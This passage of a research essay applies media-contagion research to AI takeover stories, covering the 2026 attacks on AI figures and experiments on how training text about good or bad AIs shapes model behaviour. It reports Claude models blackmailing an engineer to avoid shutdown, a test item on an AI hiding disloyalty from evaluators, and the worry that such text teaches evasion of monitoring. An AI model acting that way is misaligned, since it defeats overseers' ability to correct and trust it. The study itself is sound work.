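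In 1987 a few Viennese editors could keep most of the city from hearing about a death on the subway. Editors today have much less control, because a bystander can post the details before a reporter arrives. Guidelines for journalists also do not cover the viral republication of reports on social media, and Jang and colleagues call for measures against it.

A voluntary norm can still reduce how many people come across a harmful detail. Suppose half of what the public sees about a celebrity's death comes from news organisations, and a guideline cuts the harmful detail in their reports by a third. Total exposure then falls by a sixth. If harm is proportional to exposure, a 13% rise in suicides over 28 days becomes a rise of about 11%. In a country that expects 1,000 suicides in that period, that is about 22 fewer deaths.

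Harm may not be proportional to exposure, though. A reader can learn a new method from a single report, so cutting the number of reports by a third would do little for someone who sees the same information in several places. By contrast, each newspaper that puts something else on its front page makes the death less conspicuous, whatever people post online. Leaving out a detail protects readers most when only journalists have it, for example after an inquest few others attended.

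## How people could act on AI takeover stories

Reporting guidelines concern acts that a reader could repeat. No reader of *AI 2027* can repeat its main event, because AI systems carry it out. But readers of such a story could copy a technique from the plot, attack the people who build AI, or harm themselves out of despair. These responses involve different readers and different acts, so evidence for one is little help in judging the others.

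### Copying a technique from the plot

Most of the crimes in takeover scenarios are far beyond an ordinary reader's means. In *AI 2027*, spies working for China steal an American company's AI model, which takes the resources of a state. In one ending, AI systems later kill nearly everyone, which they can do only because machines already run the economy. A forecaster can make such events plausible with much less detail than someone would need to carry them out.

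People can copy only the easy part of a difficult crime. After *The Doomsday Flight* aired, hoaxers copied the extortion without planting a bomb. Someone inspired by a takeover story would likewise find it much easier to make a threat or stage a hoax than to carry out the threat.

Leaving out dangerous details may also protect less than it did when a screenwriter tried it in 1966, because a person who gets an idea from a story can now ask a chatbot for what the author omitted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2026 that eight in ten leading chatbots typically assisted users who were planning violent attacks. Police have found that several recent attackers or suspects used such tools, but it is unclear whether the tools helped them do anything they couldn't have done otherwise.

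No published case appears to involve a crime copied from an AI takeover story, but this is only mildly reassuring. Detailed takeover scenarios are recent, and mass shooters with a role model waited about eight years on average after the role model's attack. Investigators also may not think to ask suspects about forecasts they have read.

If readers did copy a technique from a story, they would most likely behave like viewers of *Casualty*, who seem to have changed which drug they took more than whether they took an overdose. The story would then redirect people who already meant to do harm. This could matter even if the number of attacks stayed the same, because one technique might kill thousands more people than another.

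### The attacks of April 2026

An attack on AI developers needs no technique from a takeover story, and there is at least one alleged case.

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set fire to the driveway gate and injured no one. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building.

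According to the federal complaint, the suspect was carrying a document that opposed AI and warned of human extinction. Prosecutors say its author claimed to have killed or tried to kill Altman, and that it listed the names and addresses of other AI executives and investors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* adds that a blog in the suspect's name had discussed the risk of extinction in earlier months. An FBI official said at the time that investigators still had work to do on that material.

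The suspect pleaded not guilty on 5 May. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* lists eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, as well as federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. A judge kept him in custody, citing the danger to the public and the time he had spent preparing.

One of his lawyers called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She told the court that he had worked at a pizzeria, attended community college and had no criminal record before his mental health declined, and that he had started seeing a psychiatrist in February. By July, the defence was attributing his actions to acute psychosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*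 (2026). He had a diagnosis that could have made him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not pursuing that option. On 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing for 19 August.

A second incident followed two days after the first. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) reports that police went to Altman's neighbourhood at about 3 a.m. on 12 April after a report of possible gunshots. They traced a car that had driven past a home there, detained two people and seized three firearms. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that, according to police, gunfire struck Altman's house and the two had allegedly fired at it from a vehicle. The shooting may have had nothing to do with AI. If it did, news of the firebombing might have prompted it, but two days is very little time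 and the timing alone is weak evidence.

On 6 April, someone fired 13 shots into the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a city-county councillor who supported a planned data center in his district, while his child was in the house. There was a note opposing data centers under the doormat. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and, according to CBS News, had not identified a suspect.

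The Indianapolis shooting came four days before the San Francisco firebombing, and commentators have often mentioned the two together. But prosecutors say the Texan spent weeks planning the firebombing. If so, the shooting cannot have given him the idea, although it might have influenced when he acted.

### Fear of extinction and anger over data centers

The two attacks also seem to have had different motives. The alleged San Francisco document concerned the extinction of humanity, while the Indianapolis note concerned a data center that many neighbours did not want. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) describes opposition to data centers across the county as widespread and says this was the first time it had turned violent. People object to data centers mainly because of electricity bills, noise and disruption, none of which requires believing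 that AI will take power. Mirror Indy (2026) reported that the main neighbourhood group against the project condemned the shooting.

Combining the two motives makes violence inspired by fear of AI look more common than the evidence warrants. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a Princeton group that tracks political violence, counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centers in the year to April 2026. None was an attack on an AI developer. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) describes the same kind of dispute in September, when officials received threats and police arrested residents at public meetings.

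Threats against AI companies have mixed motives too. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes a man who got into the lobby of Anthropic, another AI company, on 15 April and told a guard that one of its executives was going to be killed. He said he was there to warn someone, and the incident ended without violence or an arrest. That month another man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, allegedly threatened employees' children over something he accused the company of stealing. That sounds like a personal grievance, but a count of threats against AI companies would still include it.

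The motive attributed to an act sometimes depends on who describes it. Wilkins (2026), in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, linked vandalism in September to growing anxiety about an AI doomsday. But the graffiti called for the destruction of data centers, and people oppose data centers for many reasons. A researcher would need to know what the vandals believed before counting the case as a response to takeover stories.

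### The dispute over rhetoric

Within three days of the firebombing, officials and people in the technology industry were blaming the way critics talk about AI. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI's future effects. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers", meaning people who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, should look seriously at what they had "helped incite". Altman wrote that he sympathised with people who were wary of technology, but that everyone should "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

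Others replied that AI companies issue the same warnings. Altman and other executives have said AI could lead to mass unemployment or mass destruction. If a forecast of catastrophe is dangerous because a frightened person may act on it, it is dangerous whoever makes it, and a chief executive has a larger audience than most activists. A company's warning may even be more alarming, since the company continues to build what it warns about.

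Enthusiasm about AI can also frighten people. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports the view that describing AI as both disruptive and inevitable can make people desperate. Someone who hears that nothing can stop a technology may conclude that ordinary politics is useless, even if the speaker meant it as good news.

Critics of AI also objected to being blamed for a stranger's crime. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, rejects violence. The defence lawyer told the Associated Press (2026) that the suspect had publicly advocated peaceful measures. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on the risks of advanced AI, thought it wrong to blame the AI safety community. But he accepted that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying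 extreme action, and said that preventing this should be an ongoing effort.

In late 2025 Stop AI, a group whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, expelled one of its founders after he allegedly punched another member. When he disappeared, the group alerted the police and OpenAI because its members feared he might attack the company. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices, but no attack took place. The group behaved responsibly and took seriously the possibility that someone from its own ranks might turn violent.

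Krishnan's accusation goes too far. Inciting violence normally means urging it, and a forecast that AI may kill everyone doesn't urge anyone to do anything. Jenkins's weaker claim, that such language helps create the conditions for violence, could be true even if every warning were sincere and accurate, but it is very hard to test. If the suspect was psychotic, he might have fixed on some other prominent fear if nobody had been discussing extinction. In that case, milder rhetoric would have changed the target without preventing an attack. Or the warnings might have persuaded an unwell but otherwise peaceful man that he had to act. The public evidence doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, and a trial may not either.

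A simple calculation illustrates Covarrubias's worry about high stakes. Someone might think that an attack would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, multiply that by eight billion people, and conclude that it would save 8,000 lives. With stakes this large, almost any act seems justified. The mistake, which a frightened person may not notice, is to leave out the ways violence could make extinction more likely. For example, it could discredit people arguing for regulation or make companies more secretive. If these effects raised the risk by two in a million, the attack would be expected to cause 8,000 more deaths overall. Nobody can estimate either probability to within a millionth, so the calculation cannot support any conclusion about what to do, let alone override the ordinary moral reasons against killing.

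### Grievances and closed channels

Both sides in this dispute focus on what people say about AI, but some terrorism researchers focus on what AI does to people's lives and whether they have any peaceful way to object. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote the first book-length academic study of anti-technology extremism, distinguishes three kinds of grievance. Material grievances include lost jobs and widening inequality, and ontological ones concern a loss of meaning or human identity. Existential grievances, the only kind that has much to do with takeover stories, come from seeing technology as a threat to humanity or nature.

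An extension of his work to AI adds the idea of an "accountability gap." When a company replaces workers with software, or an algorithm rejects a claim for benefits, there may be no identifiable person who decided to harm the people affected. Their anger may then turn to a visible target, such as a chief executive, a councillor who votes for a data center, or the building itself. On this account, grievances have historically tended to escalate into violence when people felt a tangible harm and saw no legitimate way to seek redress.

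The account fits Indianapolis quite well, since residents strongly opposed the data center and their councillor supported it anyway. San Francisco is harder to explain this way, because the man had advocated peaceful measures and might have given up on them, but his lawyers attribute his actions to illness. The theory also fits too many people. Millions have grievances about AI and feel that nobody listens, and almost none of them attack anyone, so something else must distinguish the few who do. Its proponents present it as a set of categories for further research and do not claim to have tested it or to be able to predict attacks.

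Still, this theory leads to different advice from Krishnan's. If closed channels are part of the cause, treating all criticism of AI as extremism could make things worse by closing another. By autumn 2026, more researchers on political violence had taken up the subject. *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) compares the record of anti-AI violence with how earlier terrorist causes emerged, and *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (GNET, 2026) concerns the ideas themselves.

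The two explanations are compatible. A takeover scenario can make a distant possibility feel like a present harm, and if every government in the plot fails to act, it can also make peaceful politics look hopeless. The story would then contribute to a grievance without giving anyone an act to imitate.

### Responding to the message is different from imitating the plot

When a viewer of *The Doomsday Flight* telephoned an airline and demanded money, he did what the film's villain did. Someone who attacks an AI company after reading that AI will exterminate humanity is acting on a story's message, because the plot of a story like *AI 2027* contains no such attack for him to copy. He believes the message that AI is about to kill everyone, and decides for himself what to do about it. In the terms used for terrorism coverage, he gets a justification from the story, but not a technique or a promise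 of attention.

Violence of this sort is therefore not media contagion, because it repeats no act in the story. A rule against describing methods in detail would not have prevented the San Francisco attack, because the story contained no relevant method to leave out. An attacker also need not see himself as similar to any character, and if he identifies with anyone, it is probably with the victims.

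A message is also harder to trace to its source than a plot is. A copied plot leaves specific resemblances, such as those that linked the Qantas hoax to a film. A belief in coming extinction could stem from a scenario, a news article or an interview with an AI executive. Press accounts of the San Francisco complaint describe the suspect's alleged beliefs but do not connect them to a particular story.

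Some fiction combines the message with a plot that a reader could imitate. In the 1991 film *Terminator 2*, the heroes learn that one engineer's work will lead to machines taking over. One of them goes to his house to kill him but cannot go through with it, and they later destroy his research. A viewer frightened of AI could identify with these characters, who attack a developer to save the world. An enormous audience has seen the film over 35 years, and there is no evidence that anyone has imitated it. But it resembles the stories studied in contagion research much more than a forecast whose human characters are mostly officials and engineers does.

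Ordinary contagion would be more likely to start with news coverage of a real attack. Unlike a takeover story, such coverage centers on a person with whom an angry or frightened reader could identify, who does something that reader could also do and becomes known for it. KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held* reports that prosecutors say the suspect's document urged others to target technology leaders and presented his own attack as an example. If that is right, he wanted imitators, and they would be copying him rather than an AI system.

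There is reason to worry about this, but no proof that it has happened. Ellis and colleagues describe a surge in violent rhetoric and threats in the months around the attack, but do not establish what caused it. The man in Anthropic's lobby appeared five days after the firebombing, and most people in his position would have heard about it. To meet Mohiyeddini's test for influence, investigators would need to find a specific feature of the firebombing in a later person's plans or messages.

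### Despair

A frightened reader might also harm themselves. Anyone whose fears about AI have led to thoughts of suicide can call or text 988 in the United States, or call 116 123 in the United Kingdom.

The Werther effect is a poor model for this response because takeover stories are rarely about suicide and include no celebrity whose death might make suicide seem more acceptable. Any danger would come from hopelessness, which critics of *13 Reasons Why* also objected to.

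Unlike a takeover, self-harm is within a person's power, so the third link in the chain holds. But no trial seems to have measured suicidal thoughts before and after people read an AI takeover scenario. The trials of stories about coping suggest that a hopeful story can slightly reduce such thoughts, but they do not show that a bleak one increases them, particularly if it is about the future of the species rather than a personal crisis.

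Surveys of public opinion cannot show whether takeover stories cause despair. Most Americans are pessimistic about AI, but according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, this is generally due to more immediate concerns, such as automation at work or damage to human relationships. Someone in despair about AI may be worried about losing a job and may never have read a takeover story. People who are already depressed may also seek out bleak stories.

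Even a real effect would be almost impossible to detect in death statistics. At the American suicide rate, about ten in a million people would die by suicide in 28 days. If a million people read a scenario and it raised their risk by 13%, the average rise after a celebrity's suicide, there would be one or two additional deaths, among readers whom no researcher could identify. A trial that measured hopelessness or suicidal thinking would be far more informative than a count of deaths, and feasible with a few hundred participants.

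### Why counting attacks cannot yet settle the question

Researchers could try to count attacks in the weeks after a takeover story, as Phillips counted suicides after front-page suicide stories, but attacks are much too rare for this to work. Even with a generous baseline of six cases a year, from the Bridging Divides Initiative, they would expect only 0.46 incidents in 28 days (6 × 28/365).

Suppose that researchers test for a rise at the 5% level, which means accepting at most a 5% chance of announcing a rise when there was none. If incidents occur at random, two or more will fall within a given 28-day period about 8% of the time, and three or more about 1% of the time, so the researchers would need to see at least three. If a story really does double the rate, to 0.92 incidents in 28 days, the study would have only about a 7% chance of seeing three or more and so detecting the effect.

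| Incidents in a normal year | Expected in 28 days | Number needed to detect a rise | Chance of detecting a doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 0.46 | 3 | 7% |
| 24 | 1.84 | 5 | 31% |
| 60 | 4.60 | 9 | 57% |

The first row is probably the most accurate for attacks on AI developers by people who fear extinction. Even at six incidents a year, a story would have to raise the rate about ninefold for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A null result would therefore be almost no evidence that takeover stories are safe.

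Combining many stories would help in principle. If researchers pooled the 28 days after each of 20 stories, and every story doubled the rate of incidents, they would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the rise. But those periods could not overlap, so they would add up to more than a year and a half. Warnings about AI now appear so often that researchers would struggle to find any weeks without them for comparison. The number of incidents also seems to be growing for other reasons, including the spread of data centers, and researchers would have to separate that trend from the effect of the stories.

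When incidents are few, a chance cluster can also look like contagion. The Indianapolis shooting and both San Francisco incidents make three in a week, which would pass the test, but the first was about a data center, the third may have had nothing to do with AI, and nobody chose the period in advance based on a particular story. At six incidents a year, about one in 13 would be followed by two more within 28 days by chance, so such a run would begin roughly every two years. Someone who starts with a cluster and then looks for a story to explain it will usually find one.

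## How AI models could act on takeover stories in their training data

An AI model might one day be able to do what the AI systems do in *AI 2027*, which no human reader can. The web text that models train on includes the scenario and a great deal of discussion of it. A model that behaved like the AI in such a story would be repeating an act described in its training data, as hoaxers repeated the bomb threat in *The Doomsday Flight*.

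### How a story could shape a model

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. To predict stories well, it has to learn how different kinds of character behave, including fictional AIs. Developers then train it further to give the answers they want from an AI assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that the assistant is itself a character that the model assembles from those documents and that later training refines. If so, stories about AI could influence the assistant's behaviour wherever later training has not determined it.

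Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. In another case, testers gave a Claude model the start of a thought about hiding a secret goal, and the model filled in the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of AIs in takeover stories. The model almost certainly got the paperclips from such stories. But the testers had supplied the idea of a secret goal, so the case does not show that the model had one.

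In a March 2025 essay on self-fulfilling misalignment, Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that text predicting bad goals in powerful AI might help produce them. He wanted developers to test this and adjust their training, but he did not want pessimists to stop writing. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, he calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" but thinks the mechanism is probably real. He also notes that the misbehaviour researchers find in models closely matches earlier predictions online. The predictions may have caused the misbehaviour, they may simply have been right, or researchers may be finding only what they look for.

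### Training models on good and bad AIs

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words) each. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For other models, they added AI-written documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and behaves either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the text when the researchers spread them throughout training.

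The researchers scored misalignment as the percentage of questions on which a model chose the misaligned action. Each of the 4,174 questions described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. In one, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor must choose between making it loyal to the developers' goals and making it loyal to the designing AI's own goals while hiding this from evaluators. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503, drawn from textbooks, tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents did not cover.

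| Training text | Matching questions, before later training | Held-out questions, before | Matching questions, after | Held-out questions, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Negative documents throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Negative documents in the last 9% | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
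| Negative documents in the last 1% | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Positive documents throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The last two columns show scores after training on conversations and preferred answers, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Positive documents cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and the improvement carried over to the held-out questions and persisted through later training. Negative documents spread throughout training raised the rate only from 45% to 51%, and did not raise it at all on the held-out questions. A model that ignored the content of the questions would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time, so the rise to 51% could mean that the model lost a slight preference for the aligned action without gaining one for the misaligned action.

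After later training, this model chose the misaligned action 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The result fits poorly with the hypothesis, because takeover stories on the web are also scattered through a model's training text.

The best evidence for harm comes from the models trained on negative documents near the end of pretraining. They still scored 42% and 43% after later training, and did worse than the ordinary model on the held-out questions too. But Tice and colleagues trained only one model of each kind, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary between training runs. The later training was also simpler than a large developer's, and its safety examples mostly concerned misuse by people, not AIs seeking power. The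 questions tested choices between two written options, which is very different from carrying out a plan over days with real tools.

Filtering reduced misaligned choices from 34% to 28% after later training. The filter removed nearly all discussion of AI, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from removing takeover stories.

These results give little reason to worry about one more story. Suppose a scenario is 50,000 tokens long. The late negative documents totaled about 500 million tokens, or 10,000 such scenarios, and raised the final score by about nine points. If the effect were proportional, a single scenario would raise it by 0.0009 points. The first documents probably have a larger effect, since most of the change came early in the training stage that included them. But even a hundred times the effect would be less than a tenth of a point, and large commercial models are trained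 on far more text than these were.

### Tests at the AI companies

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a test of the same documents on a model about the size of its commercial model o4-mini. OpenAI trained one version on 340 million tokens of positive documents, another on the same amount of negative documents, and a third on neither. It then trained all three to reason, but left out safety training so that it would not obscure the result.

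On the questions from the original experiment, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the models that had read about good and bad AIs mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the model that had read neither. When the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence, there was no significant difference overall. OpenAI suggests that reading about misalignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent to a model and help it learn good behaviour later. These results are fairly strong evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a model copies whatever its documents describe. However, the experiment used only one set of documents, and OpenAI says that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

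In fictional test scenarios, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that safety training had not covered such situations, so the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. In a less guarded public statement, quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company said it believed the original source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation.

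Kutasov and colleagues then trained a model on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on fictional stories about AIs behaving admirably. Although the stories were not about blackmail, the model's blackmail fell from 65% to 19% of test runs. In separate experiments, the benefits of such training lasted through further training with rewards.

This is good evidence that fiction can improve a model's behaviour, but it does not show that fiction caused the blackmail. To show that, Anthropic would have had to train a comparable model without the science fiction. A remedy can work even if its opposite was not the cause. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, negative documents spread throughout training made no difference to the answers to some questions, but positive documents greatly improved those answers. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account from Anthropic, reports that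 every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this test, whereas an earlier model blackmailed up to 96% of the time. Haiku 4.5's perfect score is less informative because it was trained on very similar scenarios.

### The reply from AI 2027's authors

AI Futures Project had responded to the hypothesis before these experiments, arguing mainly that later training shapes a model's values more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, even though its pretraining data contains many stories about murderous robots. The group also discusses an earlier Anthropic experiment, in which training Claude on documents that described it as a cheat made it more likely to cheat at a task, but even simple later training removed most of the effect.

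In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. When the later training examples were consistent with both the charter and simple profit-seeking, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they changed 2% of those examples (164) to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%, although the model still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

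Later training can only do this in the situations it covers, though, and the blackmail tests seem to have found one it did not cover. A real opportunity to take power might be another, since developers cannot fully simulate one. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a related worry from Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, that the problem may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs, because text about superhuman AIs is much more negative. AI Futures Project replies that humanity will already have failed if it ever switches on a superintelligence whose behaviour depends on such details. That is a good reason to look for better alignment methods, but it does not show that the details would be harmless.

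The authors also call anything they write "a drop in the ocean", given the thousands of existing stories about good and bad AIs. They are right about a single scenario, although a famous one also leads people to write summaries and arguments about it, which can add more text than the scenario itself. They concede that if theirs proved eerily accurate, a future AI might identify with the AI in it. Their argument does not show whether the genre as a whole matters, since every author could say the same of their own contribution.

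They also say that developers could filter the data if the problem proved real, and that self-fulfilling misalignment would be good news because self-fulfilling alignment should then work too. Later results for positive documents support the idea that self-fulfilling alignment works.

### Which mechanisms carry over

Of the four mechanisms proposed for human contagion, normalisation has the closest counterpart in AI models. A model trained on thousands of documents about deceitful AIs may learn to predict deceit from an AI assistant. Documents that portray AIs positively work in the opposite direction, rather like the stories behind the Papageno effect.

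Identification has a partial counterpart in AI models. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name, apparently because the model was playing a character that safety training had not shaped. Transformer reports that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from transcripts that Anthropic researchers had published. A text about a real model may therefore be riskier than a story about an invented one, as an expert suggested to AI Futures Project.

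Details about methods could matter more for a model than for most human readers. Few people could use an account of how an AI evades its developers' monitoring, but a capable model might. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Transformer that without such text a misaligned model would have to work out how to evade monitoring for itself, and would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether stories teach models to evade monitoring.

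Fame's role in human contagion has no counterpart in AI models, because developers do not reward a model for getting into the news. Coverage of a model's misbehaviour reaches later models only as more text. A front page matters to contagion among people because many of them see it at once, whereas the effect on a model depends on how much text about a subject is in its training data and, judging by the late negative documents, on when in training that text appears.

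Models also don't choose their training data. When people choose what to read, it is hard to tell whether a story influenced them or they were already interested in it. Researchers can avoid this problem with models by training two that differ only in their training data, an experiment nobody could run on people.

General contagion among people fades within weeks, but a model's parameters stay fixed after training until its developer changes them. Any bad influence would therefore last as long as the model stayed in use unchanged. Every copy would share that influence, but the developer could correct all the copies at once.

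### Filtering and labelling

Developers have more control over what a model reads than any editor has over what the public reads. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, filtering out AI discussion helped and barely affected the model's general abilities. But adding positive documents helped much more, and filtering as well lowered the final score only slightly further, from 9% to 7%. A developer who relied on filtering alone would also have to catch most of the troublesome text (about 90%, according to Transformer), and the model would know less about the failures safety researchers might want its help to prevent.

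Labelling keeps a story about a bad AI in the training data but marks it, so that a model can learn from the story without treating it as a guide to its own behaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a tag and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents explaining that AIs may behave badly only where the tag appears. They then trained it to give dangerous advice when the tag was present. Without the tag, it misbehaved in 17% of a broad set of tests, compared with 41% for a model not trained on the documents.

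The method was unreliable on both a smaller and a larger model from the same family. Prompts that only resembled the tagged ones also brought back some of the bad behaviour. Using an ordinary written instruction to give harmful advice during training confined the dangerous advice better than the special tag did.

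## Which reporting rules could be adapted to AI scenarios

No health body, press council or AI organisation appears to have published guidelines that apply media contagion research to AI takeover scenarios. The rules assessed here therefore apply that research but are not established norms.

The closest existing proposal concerns tone. Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that people who expect the world to end soon will take more risks and accept more extreme acts. She notes that Islamic State used an apocalyptic vision to justify its brutality. She wants AI leaders to be open about risks but avoid "doomerism", so that discussion of AI is "based on facts and not fear".

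This mechanism seems weak by itself. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans, more than 100 million people, believed they were living in the end times, yet almost none of them attack anyone. Her advice is also hard to apply, because an editor can check whether an article names a suspect but not whether a researcher's sincere estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is fact or fear.

People who write about AI risk have made their own suggestions. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the user tcelferact asked people who write pessimistic posts to decide first what action they want readers to take. tcelferact was concerned about readers' distress, not violence, and rejected self-censorship. Others on similar forums have asked how to describe a takeover without giving malicious people ideas, or worried that stories about AI going wrong would end up in the training data of future models.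 None of them settled on a set of rules.

### Six rules and two kinds of writer

Journalists who cover an attack on an AI company can use the existing guidelines almost unchanged, because the guidelines already address that situation. People who write takeover scenarios need different rules, because they have no real attacker to name and many of them want to alarm people.

The evidence in this table comes from suicide and violence, because nobody has tested any of the rules on AI stories.

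| Rule | What it is meant to interrupt | Original evidence | Fit with AI scenarios | Cost to understanding | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out method detail | Learning a method | Mostly indirect | Good for steps a person could copy, poor for the rest | Low if the causes stay in | Adopt for both, narrowly in scenarios |
| Withhold attackers' names and manifestos | Fame and identification | Indirect | Poor, since there is no real attacker | Low after an arrest | Adopt for news; in scenarios, invent the companies and people |
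| Do not glorify the attacker or the AI | Identification and normalisation | Indirect | Good for human attackers, uncertain for AI | Low | Adopt for attackers; optional for AI |
| Avoid a single cause or a fixed outcome | Identification and despair | Plausible only | Good | None, and it may help | Adopt for both |
| Limit repetition | Prominence | Observational | Poor | High | Adopt for news; reject for scenarios |
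| Show how to prevent the outcome and act lawfully | Despair | Small randomised trials | Good, by analogy | Low | Adopt for both |

### Coverage of the San Francisco attack

The No Notoriety campaign's exception for attackers still at large did not apply to coverage of the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, because police arrested a suspect the same morning.

Three articles show the range. *Molotov cocktail thrown at Sam Altman's home, man arrested* (Dockery and Camino Gonzalez, 2026) is a report by the German broadcaster DW from the day of the attack. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) is an Associated Press report that Fortune published three days later. The third, Abrams's article from July, is commentary.

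| No Notoriety rule | Dockery and Camino Gonzalez | Lozano and Oyekanmi | Abrams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name him once at most | Kept | Broken (13 times) | Broken (twice) |
| No name in the headline | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| No prominent picture of him | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Do not print his manifesto | Kept | Broken (quotes a full sentence) | Kept, but summarises it |

If the Associated Press had followed the rules, its readers would have lost very little. It could have replaced 12 of the 13 mentions of the name with "the suspect" or "he." The one full sentence that Lozano and Oyekanmi quote from the alleged document is about setting an example for others, which is the part most likely to appeal to an imitator. The sentence matters as evidence of intent, but readers could have learned the same thing from a paraphrase. The report also lists what police found on the suspect. Neither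 No Notoriety nor the guidelines on mass shootings have a general rule against this. They should, because readers can learn from the list what an attacker might bring, but not why the attack happened.

The DW report is clear without the suspect's name. Readers learn what happened, where and when, and that police had made an arrest. But police had not yet identified the man, so the report does not show that DW would have left out his name if it had known it. A better example of choosing to omit a name is ABC7 San Francisco's headline for a court hearing in July, which refers only to the man accused of the attack, although his name had long been public.

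Some headlines left out the suspect's name, as the rule requires, but still defeated its purpose. Fortune's invites readers to meet him and labels him an "AI doomer". eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* puts his alleged message in the most prominent place on the page. A better rule would cover the attacker's message as well as his name.

Opinion writers were less careful. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) names the suspect in its second paragraph, treats the accusation as fact, and says "AI doomers" have begun attacking technology companies, which attributes one man's alleged crime to a movement. Lozano and Oyekanmi give readers a better basis for judging the connection by reporting a statement from the campaign group PauseAI that the suspect had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages on its forum over two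 years. None contained an explicit call to violence, though the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

These articles reveal a gap in the rules, though they are too few to show how the press as a whole behaved. No Notoriety's rules deal with the attacker's fame and do not mention the victim's address. The Associated Press report ran with a photograph of Altman's driveway and a caption naming the street. According to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, one commentator complained that news organisations had published Altman's full address and so probably contributed to the second incident near his home. Another objected to photographs of the house. The first complaint goes beyond the evidence, because Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the second incident had targeted Altman at all, and nobody has shown that the people police detained got the address from the press. Still, a home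 address is about the most useful detail a report can give an attacker, and readers do not need it to understand the attack.

### Real targets in invented stories

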